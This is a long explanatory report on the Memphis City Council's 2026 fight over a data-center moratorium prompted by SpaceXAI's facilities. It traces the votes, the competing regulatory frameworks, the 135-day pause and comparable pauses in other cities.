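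The words "primarily designed for" could also be disputed when a company converts an old building. Electrolux, for example, did not design its factory to hold servers. The city could reply that the new owner's plans count, not the original design, and a court would probably agree, since otherwise a developer could escape the moratorium by buying a warehouse. Savannah's draft explicitly prohibits converting warehouses and large industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers.

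City staff would also have to know what a building was for. SpaceXAI applied for its Minihard permit in March, but Musk did not confirm the building's purpose until months later. A moratorium based on a building's purpose works best if applicants have to state it on the form.

### SpaceXAI's fourth data center and its industrial land

The moratorium would almost certainly not have stopped Minihard, the project that prompted it. The company had applied for its permit five months before the first vote, and the 2025 vesting law probably protected the project from rules adopted after that application. A pause could still have let the city examine the fourth data center's environmental impact, as Swearengen-Washington told the council.

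The moratorium might have delayed part of the work, because a project of that size can need further permits during construction, for example for electrical equipment. State law pauses the time limit on a developer's vested rights during a moratorium, which suggests that legislators expected some protected projects to wait. But the developer would still have those rights when the moratorium ended.

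The ordinance would have delayed new data centers even on industrial land, because a by-right project still needs a building permit and the city would have stopped issuing those for data centers. Industrial zoning may have shielded SpaceXAI's existing data centers, as Hardiman judged, but the company would have had to wait if it had bought another industrial lot in Memphis and applied after the ordinance took effect.

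Expansions are harder to judge:

- **More computers in an existing building.** This would probably have been allowed, because it does not create a new data center.
- **A new building on a separate site.** The moratorium would have blocked this, whoever owned the land.
- **A new building beside an existing data center.** This could have gone either way. The definition treats a whole campus as one data center, so SpaceXAI could have argued that another building at Colossus 2 was an addition to an old data center. The city could have answered that the definition also covers "any building," which makes each one a data center in its own right.

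That argument doesn't arise under Birmingham's six-month moratorium, which halts permits for "new or expanding" data centers. The question was a practical one in Memphis because SpaceXAI had put Minihard next to a data center it already ran.

The ordinance would also have applied only within the city limits. The Daily Memphian reported in *A data-center moratorium in Memphis won't stop the booming SpaceXAI business* that SpaceXAI was building in Southaven, less than a mile from Memphis. The company could have kept expanding there throughout the year, and Memphis residents near the state line would have lived with much of the noise and exhaust.

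### The sponsors' case for time and bargaining power

Swearengen-Washington said a moratorium "does give us time and a voice" without rejecting economic development. She wanted developers to agree to hire local people, support job training and provide other benefits to nearby neighborhoods. She also wanted a full review of noise, environmental impact and strain on infrastructure. Smiley's complaint that companies had left residents and the council out of earlier talks supported the same argument, because a company that needs something from the council has a reason to talk to it first.

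The city's experience with the wastewater recycling plant supports them. Memphis had no binding contract, so it could do little except ask SpaceXAI to resume work. If the code had made the plant a condition of approving Colossus 2, the city would have been in a much stronger position.

But a moratorium gives the city power only over companies that still want to build in Memphis. SpaceXAI already had data centers running in the area, a fourth that the vesting law probably protected, and more land in Mississippi. The sponsors' argument was therefore stronger for future companies than for SpaceXAI.

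State Representative Justin Pearson, whose district includes Boxtown, supported the moratorium for a different reason. His main concern was where the pollution went, which a better deal on jobs would not fully address. Pearson lives three miles from Colossus 1 and was running for Congress at the time. "Innovation that requires somebody else's sacrifice is not progress," he said. He also said SpaceXAI had built the fourth data center "right under our noses" and that residents would bear the consequences.

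In an op-ed for the Memphis Commercial Appeal, Pearson wrote that Colossus 1 needed more than 300 megawatts and that the company's four data centers together would need 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI and Musk have given similar figures. Some of the 2 gigawatts is for a building in Southaven, where Memphis has no authority. Pearson's claim that Colossus 1 needs "millions of gallons of fresh drinking water" is less certain, since MLGW's 2024 forecast was about one million gallons a day. The site has since grown and now relies on cooling towers, so its use may well be higher.

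### Twelve months to write the rules

Protect Our Aquifer called the moratorium "12 months to write the rules that should have existed for over two years." It asked the council to set minimum standards for data centers' water sources, air pollution, public notice and community benefits. It also wanted the council to give voting seats to residents who live with the effects of data centers, alongside experts from different industries. It asked SpaceXAI for a detailed schedule and a completion date for the recycling plant.

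Twelve months looks reasonable for writing and adopting data center rules, though a city that already had a good draft might finish sooner. Two council members presented draft frameworks two weeks after the first vote, and Wade said that one of them would move things along "faster than a year." But the rules would still have to go through the joint city-county process for amending the Unified Development Code, which in 2012 took about six months even before the county commission voted. Sarah Houston, who runs Protect Our Aquifer, wanted the city and county to write the rules together, and said "that's going to take time."

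The council would have difficulty regulating air pollution however long it took. The county health department issues the air permits, so the council would have to work through land use, for instance by limiting where a data center can put its own power plant. No Memphis rule would apply to the Southaven turbines. New rules could require the next developer to build a recycling plant similar to SpaceXAI's, but they would not by themselves make SpaceXAI finish its own.

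### The chamber's case against a pause

The Greater Memphis Chamber, which had recruited SpaceXAI, asked the council to vote no. It argued that other communities oppose data centers because they lack the power, water, infrastructure or location to support them, while Memphis has what the industry needs. The chamber said a moratorium would give up that advantage just when the city's competitive position "has never been stronger." It also said it was committed to ensuring that any further data centers invested sustainably in the community.

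The chamber had good reason to worry about delay. SpaceXAI had come to Memphis because it wanted to open quickly, and a company in the same position would probably not have waited out a one-year moratorium. It could have gone to Southaven, and Memphis would have lost the property taxes.

Its claim about the city's resources is weaker. With enough power available in Memphis in 2024, SpaceXAI would have had much less reason to bring in turbines. The company later got a 150-megawatt substation, but in 2026 it still relied on its own power plant in Mississippi for Colossus 2. The city has plenty of groundwater, but the company and local officials had agreed that industry should use recycled wastewater for cooling, and the plant to supply it was unfinished.

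The chamber and the sponsors meant different things by leverage. The chamber thought it came from having several companies that wanted to build in Memphis, and that a moratorium would drive some of them away. The sponsors thought it came from the power to refuse a permit, which the council did not have over a by-right project. A city needs both to get a good deal, because the council can bargain only if a company wants to build and needs its approval. The events of 2024 fit the sponsors' view better, since a company badly wanted Memphis's land and power but the council got no chance to set terms. A moratorium would have corrected that only if permanent rules followed it, because during the 12 months the council could not have offered a developer approval in return for better terms.

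### A regional pause

On the day of the first vote, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group, proposed a much larger halt, an 18-month moratorium in Tennessee, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Florida, so that the states could "proactively set the terms of the buildout instead of inheriting costly risks." It wanted the states to use the time to study how AI companies handle their projects, the risks to different parts of the economy, and the costs to communities, states and the region.

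A regional moratorium would have partly answered the chamber's objection. If five states had stopped approving data centers at once, developers could not have pitted cities in those states against each other. Memphis would have gained less than most places because it borders Mississippi and Arkansas, which were not on the list. SpaceXAI could still have built in Southaven, Mississippi. The regional proposal was also separate from the Memphis ordinance, which in August was for a 12-month moratorium.

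### Janika White's question about lawsuits

Council member Janika White asked whether the moratorium could expose the council and the city to lawsuits, and what other "collateral consequences" it might have. The data center company DC Blox had recently sued Nashville in federal court, claiming that that city's moratorium and other measures unlawfully targeted the company.

Nashville had done far more than pause permits. Its council rejected a plan for a data center near the Nashville Zoo and Fisk University and passed laws to keep data centers away from sensitive places such as zoos. It also moved to let the city take the land by eminent domain, the power to buy private property without the owner's consent. The Memphis ordinance applied to every developer and did not single out a piece of land, so a claim of targeting would be harder to prove. SpaceXAI's lawyers could still have pointed out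 that Smiley said he had proposed the measure because of the company's fourth data center.

The state legislature might also have reacted to a moratorium. Some supporters of local control feared that legislators would restrict what cities could do about data centers. Memphis could have passed a moratorium, spent months writing rules and then lost the power to enforce them. Waiting would not have removed that risk, because the legislature could act whether or not Memphis did. In August, State Senator Heidi Campbell, a Nashville Democrat, announced plans for a bill to guarantee local governments the power to approve or reject data centers.

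### The votes of 18 August

The committee approved the ordinance on 18 August and sent it to the full council, which took it up later that day. All thirteen members, including White, voted yes on the first reading. The ordinance needed seven votes to pass that reading.

The unanimous vote was limited evidence of support, because a member with doubts could vote yes to keep the discussion going and still vote no on the third reading. In October, only six members voted for the long moratorium. The first reading also had no legal effect on its own, so a developer with industrial land in Memphis could keep applying under the old rules until the ordinance passed all three readings.

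## From the second reading to the defeat, September to 20 October 2026

The council passed the moratorium on its second reading on 1 September, two weeks after the 13-0 vote, but members no longer agreed about it. Hardiman (2026) reported in *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* that some people had begun to push back and that two council members had proposed regulatory frameworks as a middle ground. These were written proposals for permanent data center rules, offered alongside or instead of a moratorium. Other members tried to delay the frameworks with procedural maneuvers.

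Part of the early support may have been routine. Memphis City Council's agenda for a July 2026 meeting lists the first and second readings of general ordinances on the consent agenda, where councils usually approve routine items together without debate. If the council handled the moratorium the same way, a yes vote at either reading was the normal way to advance an ordinance.

### Spinosa's framework

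Philip Spinosa presented his framework on 1 September to the Planning and Zoning Committee, which he chaired. The Memphis Flyer described it as having five pieces, which appear to be:

- compliance with environmental standards
- protection for utility customers from infrastructure costs
- security of the aquifer and the water supply
- protection for communities and residents
- local economic participation and permanent jobs

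Spinosa compared the growth of data centers to the space race. He said Memphis could let companies in without having to accept their terms. "We have not exercised our leverage to benefit the entire community," he said, according to Word In Black. The moratorium's sponsors had made much the same complaint in August, but Spinosa's plan would have let construction continue.

He called the framework "a first step" that would establish principles and set expectations. But a principle such as water security cannot bind a developer until it becomes a requirement that city staff can check on a permit application, like a limit in gallons per day.

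The council also could not have carried out all of it alone, because air permits and grid power are largely outside its control. Spinosa recognized this and asked the city, the county, TVA, MLGW and residents to work on solutions together. That was sensible, but it would probably have taken months, and developers could meanwhile have kept filing applications under the old rules.

### Warren's ban on heavy water use

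Jeff Warren's framework was stricter about water. It would have banned data centers whose cooling evaporates large amounts of water or draws large amounts from local sources. It also called for public disclosure, enforcement and penalties for future expansions. Warren said people did not want data centers "coming in where we can't say how they're using our resources."

SpaceXAI operates two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1 now relies on cooling towers, which evaporate water, so Warren's rule would probably have kept out another data center like it. Colossus 2 mainly uses fans and sealed coolers, so a similar data center might well have passed. The company powers Colossus 2 with dozens of gas turbines in Southaven, and the water rule would not have limited exhaust from turbines like these.

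A ban on evaporation could also have ruled out cooling with recycled wastewater, which the city had spent two years trying to get for Colossus 1. To avoid that, the council would have had to limit the ban to drinking water or aquifer water. It would also have had to define "large amounts" with a number.

Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer wanted the rules to cover water and turbines. She also asked the council to ban city officials from signing nondisclosure agreements like those MLGW officials signed over Colossus in 2024. A ban would have reduced that secrecy without changing the zoning code, but the chamber, a private nonprofit, could still have kept a company's plans secret.

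### Wade's argument about rules and pauses

Council attorney Allan Wade told members that the moratorium would give them time to develop a framework like Spinosa's. "Once you have something in place that regulates the playing field," he said, the moratorium would no longer be needed.

Word In Black concluded that a framework would make the moratorium moot and allow more data centers in vulnerable communities. The first conclusion follows from Wade's statement, but the second depends on how strict the rules are. Strict rules could keep data centers out of places where the current code allows them. Still, residents had reason to worry that the council would quickly adopt weak rules and use them to end the pause.

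Wade's argument applies only to rules already in force. A framework presented in committee has no legal effect, and turning one into law would probably have taken months, so the existence of two drafts was a poor reason to vote against a pause.

### The objection about Black neighborhoods

Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whom Word In Black described in September as a co-sponsor of the moratorium, said the proposed rules did not address the placement of data centers in Black communities. She noted that every data center already built in Memphis was in a Black neighborhood. She had been working on her own framework with Erika Sugarmon, a Shelby County commissioner, but said the council had told her she could not pursue it. Sugarmon's involvement could have helped because the county commission must approve changes to the shared code.

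During public comment, community organizer Amber Sherman called the committee meeting a "mess" and said Spinosa had responded to a clear request for a moratorium with "a framework for data centers that we didn't ask for." She asked why council members, "especially the white ones," so often disregarded the community, and accused the council of trying to appease businesses and donors.

Spinosa, who represents a mostly white district, argued that the city should make sure everyone benefits from data centers and that companies should not set all the terms. That did not answer Cooper-Sutton's objection about who lives next to the buildings, because a neighborhood can receive a share of the tax revenue, as those near Colossus already do, and still have the noise and exhaust.

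Better standards would not by themselves change where data centers go. SpaceXAI chose industrial land near Black neighborhoods, and under a framework that limits water use and noise but leaves the zoning alone, the next developer would go to the same districts. Changing that would take a rule on location, such as a minimum distance from homes or a limit on new sources of pollution in areas that already have several. Spinosa's section on protecting residents could have grown to include such a rule. The moratorium had no siting rule either, but it would have held off new applicants while the council wrote one.

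### The postponements and the meeting of 6 October

The council held the first two readings two weeks apart, a pace that would have put the third on 15 September. The third reading was still pending on 6 October, when the council postponed the vote "yet again," according to The Daily Memphian's *Anger erupts at City Hall as data center pause vote pushed*. The council had therefore postponed it at least once before, most likely on 15 September. The reasons for the delays are unclear.

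The moratorium was the first of more than 30 items on the agenda for 6 October. The council postponed it despite a protest, and people in the chamber reacted angrily. People at the scene told the newspaper that police and City Hall security cleared the room. The rest of the meeting was cancelled. Gainor and Reiss also reported calls to police and a fist fight at City Hall. The disorder probably did not cause the postponement, since people were largely angry about the postponement itself.

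Nine weeks passed between the first reading and the final vote, nearly half as long as the pause the council eventually adopted. That gave developers plenty of time to apply under the old rules and council members more time to prepare alternatives.

### The testimony and Logan's argument on 20 October

The moratorium came back on 20 October, with new security measures at City Hall. Five ordinances and a resolution on data centers were at the top of the agenda, according to The Daily Memphian's *Data center moratorium returns to City Council with new security measures*. Members could now vote against the moratorium and still vote for another measure on data centers.

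A large crowd came to support the moratorium. Johnathan Isom, cofounder of the community service group Young Minds United, acknowledged the promises of jobs and investment but asked the council to also consider the city's air, water and electricity. He said the purpose was "not to stop progress" but to give Memphis time to study the risks and set up protections, the West Kentucky Star reported. He wanted to make sure communities were not "left behind like we've been left behind for so long."

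Isom argued for time, and on that point he was close to members who preferred a shorter pause. They could accept everything he said about the risks and still disagree about how many months the city needed. His testimony was much harder to reconcile with a vote against any pause.

Council member Rhonda Logan argued that the council's power lay in land use. She said Musk bought the land, built the facility and opened it because the site was "zoned industrial." She was right about the law, but in calling zoning the "only reason" Musk could come, she left out the vacant factory, the power lines and the chamber's recruiting. Other Memphis sites had the same zoning but did not attract a company like his.

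An item on the council's July agenda helps explain what Logan meant. An applicant who wanted to open a childcare center at 2465 Millbrook Avenue needed a special use permit, which the council grants or refuses for a particular property. The planning staff and the Land Use Control Board both recommended approval with conditions. Colossus had not needed such a council vote. If the code required the same permit for data centers, the council could reject a data center or set conditions on it before construction began.

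The council has some power beyond land use. It approves MLGW's budget and larger contracts, and Houston's proposed ban on nondisclosure agreements would not have involved zoning. Still, land use is the council's most direct way to control a privately owned building that has not been built. Logan's argument supports a pause long enough to change the zoning, but it does not show whether that takes 135 days or 18 months.

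### How long the defeated moratorium was

The defeated moratorium was probably 18 months long by the time of the vote, although its sponsors had introduced it as a one-year halt. The best evidence is two CNN stories from 20 October. That morning, Gainor (2026) wrote in *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* that the council would consider a pause of "up to a year." That night, Gainor and Reiss reported that it had rejected an 18-month pause. Gainor worked on both stories, so the change was probably deliberate. Two days later, the West Kentucky Star also reported the length as 18 months.

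CBS News published its story half an hour after CNN's and kept the one-year figure. Building Design + Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, published on 2 November, also kept it. Both outlets may have relied on the original description, which had been accurate for two months.

The Daily Memphian's *City Council votes down data center pause* called the defeated moratorium "indefinite." Bill Dries, one of the reporters on that story, had called it a one-year moratorium in his preview of the second reading, which also suggests that the text had changed. An ordinance that lasted until the city adopted its rules, with a limit of 18 months, could fit both new descriptions. Wittenberg had similarly described the August version as a pause until officials could consider new zoning requirements. A moratorium with no limit is less likely, because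 Wade had told the council on 1 September that it could not continue one indefinitely.

The most likely explanation is that the council amended the ordinance on or shortly before 20 October, but this is an inference. Lengthening a moratorium that was losing votes would have been an odd tactic, and reporters might have confused the Memphis moratorium with a separate 18-month regional one that an environmental group proposed in August. But if they did, CNN must have introduced the error between morning and night, and the West Kentucky Star must have repeated it or made it independently. The sponsors also had a practical reason to want more time, since Houston had urged the city and county to write their rules together and warned that this would be slow.

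An 18-month limit would have been harder to defend in court than a one-year limit. It would also have given members who had accepted the shorter limit in August a new reason to vote no.

### The 6-6 and 7-5 votes

The council voted on the long moratorium first, and it failed 6-6. The council then passed the 135-day pause 7-5, the West Kentucky Star reported. The Daily Memphian's subscriber-only article *How the City Council voted on data centers* covers the members' votes on both proposals.

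| Vote | Yes | No | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, first reading, 18 August | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Long moratorium, 20 October | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 135-day pause, 20 October | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Each October total includes only twelve of the thirteen members. The other member was absent, abstained or was recused, and may have been a different member each time. A yes from the thirteenth member would have passed the long moratorium 7-6.

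Assuming the council's membership had not changed since August, the moratorium lost seven of its thirteen supporters. Six voted no and one did not vote either way. At least one of those seven voted for the 135-day pause. In the simplest case, all six remaining supporters of the moratorium voted for the pause and one other member joined them. The totals would also fit if some of the six rejected 135 days as too short and more of the moratorium's opponents voted for the pause.

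By October, members had several possible reasons to change their votes. They could support regulation without a long halt through the frameworks, or support a shorter halt through the second proposal. Janika White's August question about lawsuits was a third possible reason, though a weaker one if members knew how the Nashville case was going. By 22 October a federal judge had dismissed the developer's suit in that case, and the developer planned to amend its complaint.

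A preference for a shorter halt cannot explain every change. All thirteen members voted in August for a moratorium of up to a year, but five voted against the 135-day pause. Some of the five may have opposed it because they wanted a longer one. Any of the five who also voted against the long moratorium went from supporting a halt of up to a year to opposing both halts within nine weeks.

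## What the 135-day pause does and the rules drafted under it

The 135-day pause stops new data center applications in Memphis through 5 March 2027 (Cardozo, 2026, *Paul Young defiende pausa de 135 días para nuevas solicitudes*). It does not affect the buildings for which SpaceXAI already has permits. The city is supposed to use the time to write permanent rules, and Mayor Paul Young has said the city could extend the pause if it needs longer.

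### How the council passed it in one night

A Memphis ordinance needs three readings. The proposed moratorium took nine weeks to reach its third, while the pause passed in a single evening. The West Kentucky Star called the pause an ordinance, but Cardozo described it as an amendment.

Both descriptions could be right. The proposed moratorium had already passed two readings, and several other data center ordinances were on the agenda that night. If members shortened one that was ready for its final vote, the 7-5 vote would have counted as the third reading. In that case, members may have voted 6-6 on the long version and 7-5 on the short one.

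The end date also suggests that the pause took effect immediately. A new ordinance would have had only its first reading on 20 October. The council usually leaves two weeks between readings, so the third would have come on 17 November, and a 135-day pause starting then would end on 1 April 2027.

The pause could also have been adopted by resolution, since a resolution needs only one vote and would fit the dates, and one about data centers was on the same agenda. But a resolution would be a weaker basis for the pause, because the zoning code is an ordinance and a council generally can't suspend an ordinance by resolution. A developer with a by-right project could argue that the city still owed it a permit.

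The 135-day pause ends on 4 March 2027 if counted from the vote on 20 October. The reported end date of 5 March is consistent with counting from the next day. The difference would matter only to a developer that applied on 5 March, because Tennessee now judges a project by the rules in force on the day the developer applies.

### What it stops

Cardozo reported that the pause suspends new applications, while the West Kentucky Star reported that it halts approvals. The difference matters for projects filed before 20 October. If the pause covers only new applications, city staff can keep processing those projects and issue their permits. If it covers approvals, the projects have to wait until March, although the vesting law probably protects them from any new rules.

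The first version is safer for the city when a project is filed during the pause, because refusing the application makes it harder for the developer to lock in the old rules.

The table compares the pause with the proposed moratorium. Hardiman and the ordinance's title are the sources for the moratorium's scope, and Dries is the source for the work it required.

| | Proposed moratorium | 135-day pause |
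|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 12 months in August; probably up to 18 by the final vote | 135 days, through 5 March 2027 |
| Scope | Building permits and site plans for new data centers; the title also covered accepting applications | New applications, and possibly all approvals |
| Exemptions | Data centers already operating | Projects with permits, including Colossus 2 |
| Work required | Rules for data centers in the Unified Development Code | A review of zoning and other issues, leading to rules |
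| SpaceXAI's fourth data center | Almost certainly would not have stopped it | Almost certainly does not stop it |

The defeated moratorium and the 135-day pause differ mainly in length. Neither would close a building or apply in Southaven, and both left the rules to be written later. The case for the longer one depends mostly on how long those rules take to write and pass.

### SpaceXAI's plans during the pause

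Young said the pause does not affect the Colossus 2 complex in Whitehaven because the city has already approved its permits. The exemption probably also covers Minihard, the fourth data center, which is next door. It would not cover another building on the same land, since it depends on permits the company already holds.

The company may well want more buildings. Musk wants it to have about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in the Memphis area by the end of 2026 and at least 13 by the end of 2027, Cardozo reported. Thirteen gigawatts is about 38 times Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1. The company could not reach 13 gigawatts with the sites it had in September, so it would need many new buildings, new land or both.

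Any part of this plan that the company wants to build inside the city would need new applications. But the pause ends almost ten months before Musk's 2027 deadline, and the company can keep building in Mississippi in the meantime. The permanent rules matter far more to a plan of that size than a delay of four and a half months. Young said he had not met Musk, though he had met other senior people at the company.

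### The mayor's 90-day study

Young had started his own review before the council voted. On Friday 9 October, three days after the disrupted council meeting, he issued an executive order for a 90-day working group to develop guidelines, according to The Daily Memphian's *Young orders 90-day data center review*. The city's chief operating officer leads the group, and the mayor appoints its experts. The group must also explain to the public how data centers work and what effects they might have.

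Johnson (2026), in *Mayor Paul Young Signs Order for 90-Day Data Center Study*, listed its subjects:

- land use and neighborhood protections
- infrastructure
- air quality
- water and the aquifer
- energy and utility costs
- noise

The order concerns large data centers, including hyperscale ones, so it is narrower than the proposed moratorium, whose definition had no minimum size. If the final rules follow the study, most of them may not apply to small facilities.

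In August, Protect Our Aquifer asked for voting seats for residents who live with the effects of data centers. A panel of experts chosen by the mayor falls short of that, though Young could still appoint some of these residents. He would have a practical reason to do so, because the group's recommendations need approval from both the county commission and a divided council, and residents have already filled the council chamber once over rules they felt came from someone else.

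### Whether the rules can pass by March

The 90 days end on 7 January 2027, 57 days before the pause ends. In those 57 days, the planning staff would have to turn the recommendations into code, the Land Use Control Board would have to review them, and the city council and county commission would have to vote.

If the council keeps meeting on the first and third Tuesdays of the month, as it did when it discussed data centers in 2026, its last regular meeting before the pause ends will be on 2 March. To hold a third reading that day, it would have to hold the first on 2 February and the second on 16 February, so the board would have to finish its work in January. The county commission would have to act over the same weeks, which is possible, since it and the council approved the original code on consecutive days in 2010.

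The table compares this schedule with that of the 2012 code amendments, which took the board three months and the council another 96 days.

| Step | Fastest schedule | At the 2012 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's working group finishes | 7 January 2027 | 7 January 2027 |
| Land Use Control Board makes its recommendation | Late January | Early April |
| City council approves the rules | 2 March | Mid-July |
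| County commission approves them | By 5 March | July or later |

The fastest schedule allows less than four weeks to write the final text, give notice of a hearing and hold it. One postponement like those in September and October would push the council's vote past the deadline.

The city can save time by not waiting for the study, and the council had draft rules in November. But even if the board had received a finished draft on the day the pause passed, the council would have approved it in late April at the 2012 pace, about seven weeks after the end of the pause. The 2012 amendments covered many parts of the code, so rules for one kind of building might move faster. However, most of the 2012 changes were clarifications, and data center rules will be much more contentious.

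The rules therefore probably won't be in force by 5 March unless the council, the board and the county all hurry. The City of Knoxville gave itself a year for similar work.

If the pause lapses before new rules are in place, the old code will apply again, and data centers would be allowed by right on industrial land. The pause ends on Friday 5 March, so a developer could file on Monday 8 March and claim the protection of the old rules. Developers know the date, and a company with land in Memphis could have its drawings ready.

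An extension would avoid that, but if it takes a new ordinance, the first reading has to happen by 2 February, at the same meeting as the first reading of the rules in the fastest schedule. Members would have to decide whether they need more time without knowing how the rules are progressing. They could shorten the process by amending an ordinance that has already passed two readings, as they may have done in October.

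The extension would also need seven votes, the same number the pause got, so it could fail if one of those members changed sides. The legal risk is smaller, because even with an extension of several months, the pause would total less than a year. Charlotte, North Carolina, recently extended its own short pause to October 2027 at the latest, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

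### The drafts of November

The Daily Memphian's *Proposed Memphis data center regulations start to show up in writing* reported that by November the council and the city's planners were working on more specific ideas. The council had paused "a raft of similar and competing proposals" while it drafted the regulations and land-use requirements.

The paused proposals probably include the frameworks that Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren presented in September, or ordinances based on them. Setting them aside makes sense if the planners are combining them. Separate water rules from two members, for example, could have left a developer with two different limits, and each set of rules would have had to go through the board and the county separately.

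Combining the proposals into a single package also has a drawback, because the easy ones must wait until the most difficult one is ready. While the proposals were separate, council members could have passed an easy one early, such as a requirement for public notice, and argued about water later.

The exact limits in the Memphis draft are unclear. Two nearby cities have published proposals on most of the same subjects. These proposals show what Memphis could require and where a zoning code stops being useful.

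### Location and distance from homes

A zoning code is strongest at regulating where data centers can go. The city can name the districts that allow them, and staff can check a distance on a map before issuing a permit.

Olive Branch, Mississippi, a suburb of Memphis, has proposed sorting data centers into three tiers. Those in the largest tier, over 250,000 square feet, would have to be at least 2,000 feet from public facilities and some homes, according to The Daily Memphian's *It could soon be more difficult to build data centers*. Minihard, at 312,000 square feet, would be in that tier.

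The rule would do less in Memphis than it appears to. The only homes it protects are single-family houses on land zoned agricultural-residential, so a Memphis version would have to be extended to ordinary city neighborhoods. Boxtown is about a mile from Colossus 1, well beyond the rule's 2,000 feet (a little over a third of a mile), so the same rule in 2024 would not have moved the building farther away. It might have kept the Southaven power plant away from Colonial Hills, which the plant borders.

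A much longer minimum distance could exclude most of the city's industrial land, which would amount to a ban and invite a stronger legal challenge. A rule based on the number of pollution sources already in an area would better address Yolanda Cooper-Sutton's objection that the September proposals did not address the placement of data centers in Black communities. That rule would be harder to write, because the city would have to decide which sources count and how many are too many.

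### Noise and water

A Nashville bill would limit data centers to 65 decibels during the day and 55 at night, according to the Nashville Scene. Most people hear a ten-decibel increase as roughly twice as loud. The city can require a noise study with the application, and an inspector can later check compliance with a meter.

The usual decibel scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a data center could meet an ordinary limit and still keep its neighbors awake. Memphis would need a separate limit for low frequencies to prevent that. The acoustics firm that studied the Southaven turbines was concerned with low-frequency noise.

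The same bill requires a closed-loop water system, which is meant to keep polluted water out of community water sources. Staff can check the type of cooling system on the building plans, but the plans don't show how much water it will use over ten years, so a limit on use needs meters and regular reports. Olive Branch has proposed water limits and usage reports. In Memphis, MLGW already measures the water it sells, and the code could require a data center to let the utility share those figures with the city.

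Companies can also change a data center's equipment after it opens, as SpaceXAI did with the chillers at Colossus 1. A rule that applies only when the city issues a building permit would not have covered that change. The code would have to require a new approval whenever a company changes how a data center cools its computers.

### Power, air and public notice

The council has less control over power and air, which are mostly up to TVA and the county health department. A zoning code can set where on a site a company may put generators and how far they must be from homes.

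The code could also make a data center's opening depend on those agencies' decisions. Memphis could require a company to show proof of a power supply, and a county air permit for any turbines, before it opened a data center. At Colossus 1, where the turbines first ran without air permits, this rule would have forced the company to wait or find other power. It would be less useful against turbines in Mississippi, unless applicants had to disclose where all their power came from.

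Protection from higher electric bills belongs mostly in MLGW's rates, which the council approves. Spinosa also wanted to cover jobs and local hiring, but these are hard to enforce through zoning. It works best for things an inspector can measure, such as a building's distance from a school, and can't easily make an owner hire anyone. Hiring promises need a signed contract, and Memphis never had one for the wastewater recycling plant.

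A public notice requirement is simpler and might change the most. The Nashville bill would require large data centers to get a special exception from the zoning appeals board after a public hearing. Olive Branch would also make data centers a conditional use, which needs its own approval. Memphis could require a special use permit for data centers. That rule would have let the council know about Minihard long before Musk named it on social media.

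The permit would also give the council the bargaining power that the moratorium's sponsors wanted, without stopping construction across the city. But every project would then need a political decision, and companies in a hurry might go elsewhere. Clear standards would reduce that risk, since a developer that met them could expect approval.

Because of SpaceXAI's vested rights, these rules, even if strict, would have little effect on the existing data centers and would mainly affect future ones.

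### Reactions to the shorter pause

The large crowd at the October meeting had come to support the long moratorium, and Young acknowledged the next day that residents who wanted it were frustrated. He said the city needed to stop approving projects until it had rules, whether the halt lasted 135 days or a year. He also said his staff would try to meet the council's expectations.

His argument is right, because a pause of any length is useful if the rules are ready when it ends, but it doesn't address the residents' main worry. The 135-day pause leaves the city almost no time for a late study or a postponed hearing, which a year would have allowed.

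Protect Our Aquifer had the same concern. Its director, Sarah Houston, told the council in September that a pause would let the city "get these guardrails right," according to the Memphis Flyer. The joint city-county rules she wanted will be hard to finish by March.

It is less clear what the Greater Memphis Chamber and SpaceXAI think of the shorter pause. The chamber opposed the moratorium in August because it feared losing projects, and a 135-day pause should worry it less than a year-long one. The delay could still matter to a company that builds as fast as SpaceXAI, which by Musk's count opened the first Colossus in 122 days. But SpaceXAI itself has little reason to object while its permits remain valid and it can build in Southaven.

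In November the council was working on the permanent rules, and there was no sign of a new push for the longer moratorium. Its supporters may not need one, because they could get nearly the same result by extending the pause. Members who voted for the 135 days in October would find it awkward to let the pause lapse with the rules unfinished.

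## How pauses in other cities have fared

Memphis has 135 days to write its data center rules, and two other cities have tried pauses of about that length. Nashville's lasted 133 days and ended on 1 December 2026. Charlotte, North Carolina, began with a 150-day pause and then extended it by almost a year. Cheyenne, Wyoming, rejected a one-year pause in May.

### How many places have paused data centers

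*Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium* (Meadows, 2026) reported on 27 May that lawmakers in at least 14 states had recently introduced or considered bills to slow or temporarily stop data center construction. This is the best national figure, but it counts states rather than cities, and the article gives no method for the count. Many such bills never become law, so the figure is a better guide to political interest than to actual pauses.

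At least eight cities had adopted pauses on new data centers by early December 2026: Birmingham, Charlotte, Denver, Knoxville, Little Rock, McMinnville, Memphis and Nashville. This count comes from news reports and city documents, and it leans heavily toward Tennessee and nearby states. The real total is probably much higher, since a small town can pass a moratorium without drawing attention outside its county.

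Nobody can work out what share of pauses end in rules without a full count. The known cases may also be more troubled than most, because lawsuits and angry hearings are more likely to make the news than quiet zoning amendments.

### Charlotte's 150 days

Charlotte's council approved its pause on 8 June 2026, four weeks after staff first briefed members on data centers. The city stopped accepting, processing and approving applications, but projects approved before that date could continue.

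Charlotte divided its 150-day pause in half. In the first 75 days, staff would study the effects of data centers and other places' rules for them. In the second 75, ending on 5 November, staff would propose any changes to the city code, which would then need a public hearing and a council vote.

In that time, Charlotte held a focus group with technical experts in July and six community sessions, and it set up a task force to meet seven times. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, wrote a report for the city on the known effects of data centers and how other local governments had responded. The report did not directly recommend any changes to the city's rules.

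On 14 September, 98 days into the pause, staff told the council that it might need an extension. The council held a hearing on 12 October and approved the extension two weeks later, ten days before the pause would have ended. The pause can now last until 18 October 2027, which would bring it to 497 days, more than three times its original length.

During the extension, the city intends to work with a consultant on policy language and on detailed requirements for limiting the harm from data centers. It also has to coordinate with agencies that control matters outside its authority, and the task force still has to consolidate its recommendations. The first 150 days seem to have gone mostly to study and public meetings rather than detailed drafting.

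Memphis has 15 fewer days than Charlotte had, and a longer approval process. It also helped Charlotte that its code already defined data centers, as "telecommunications and data storage facilities." Memphis was ahead in already having the Spinosa and Warren frameworks when its pause began.

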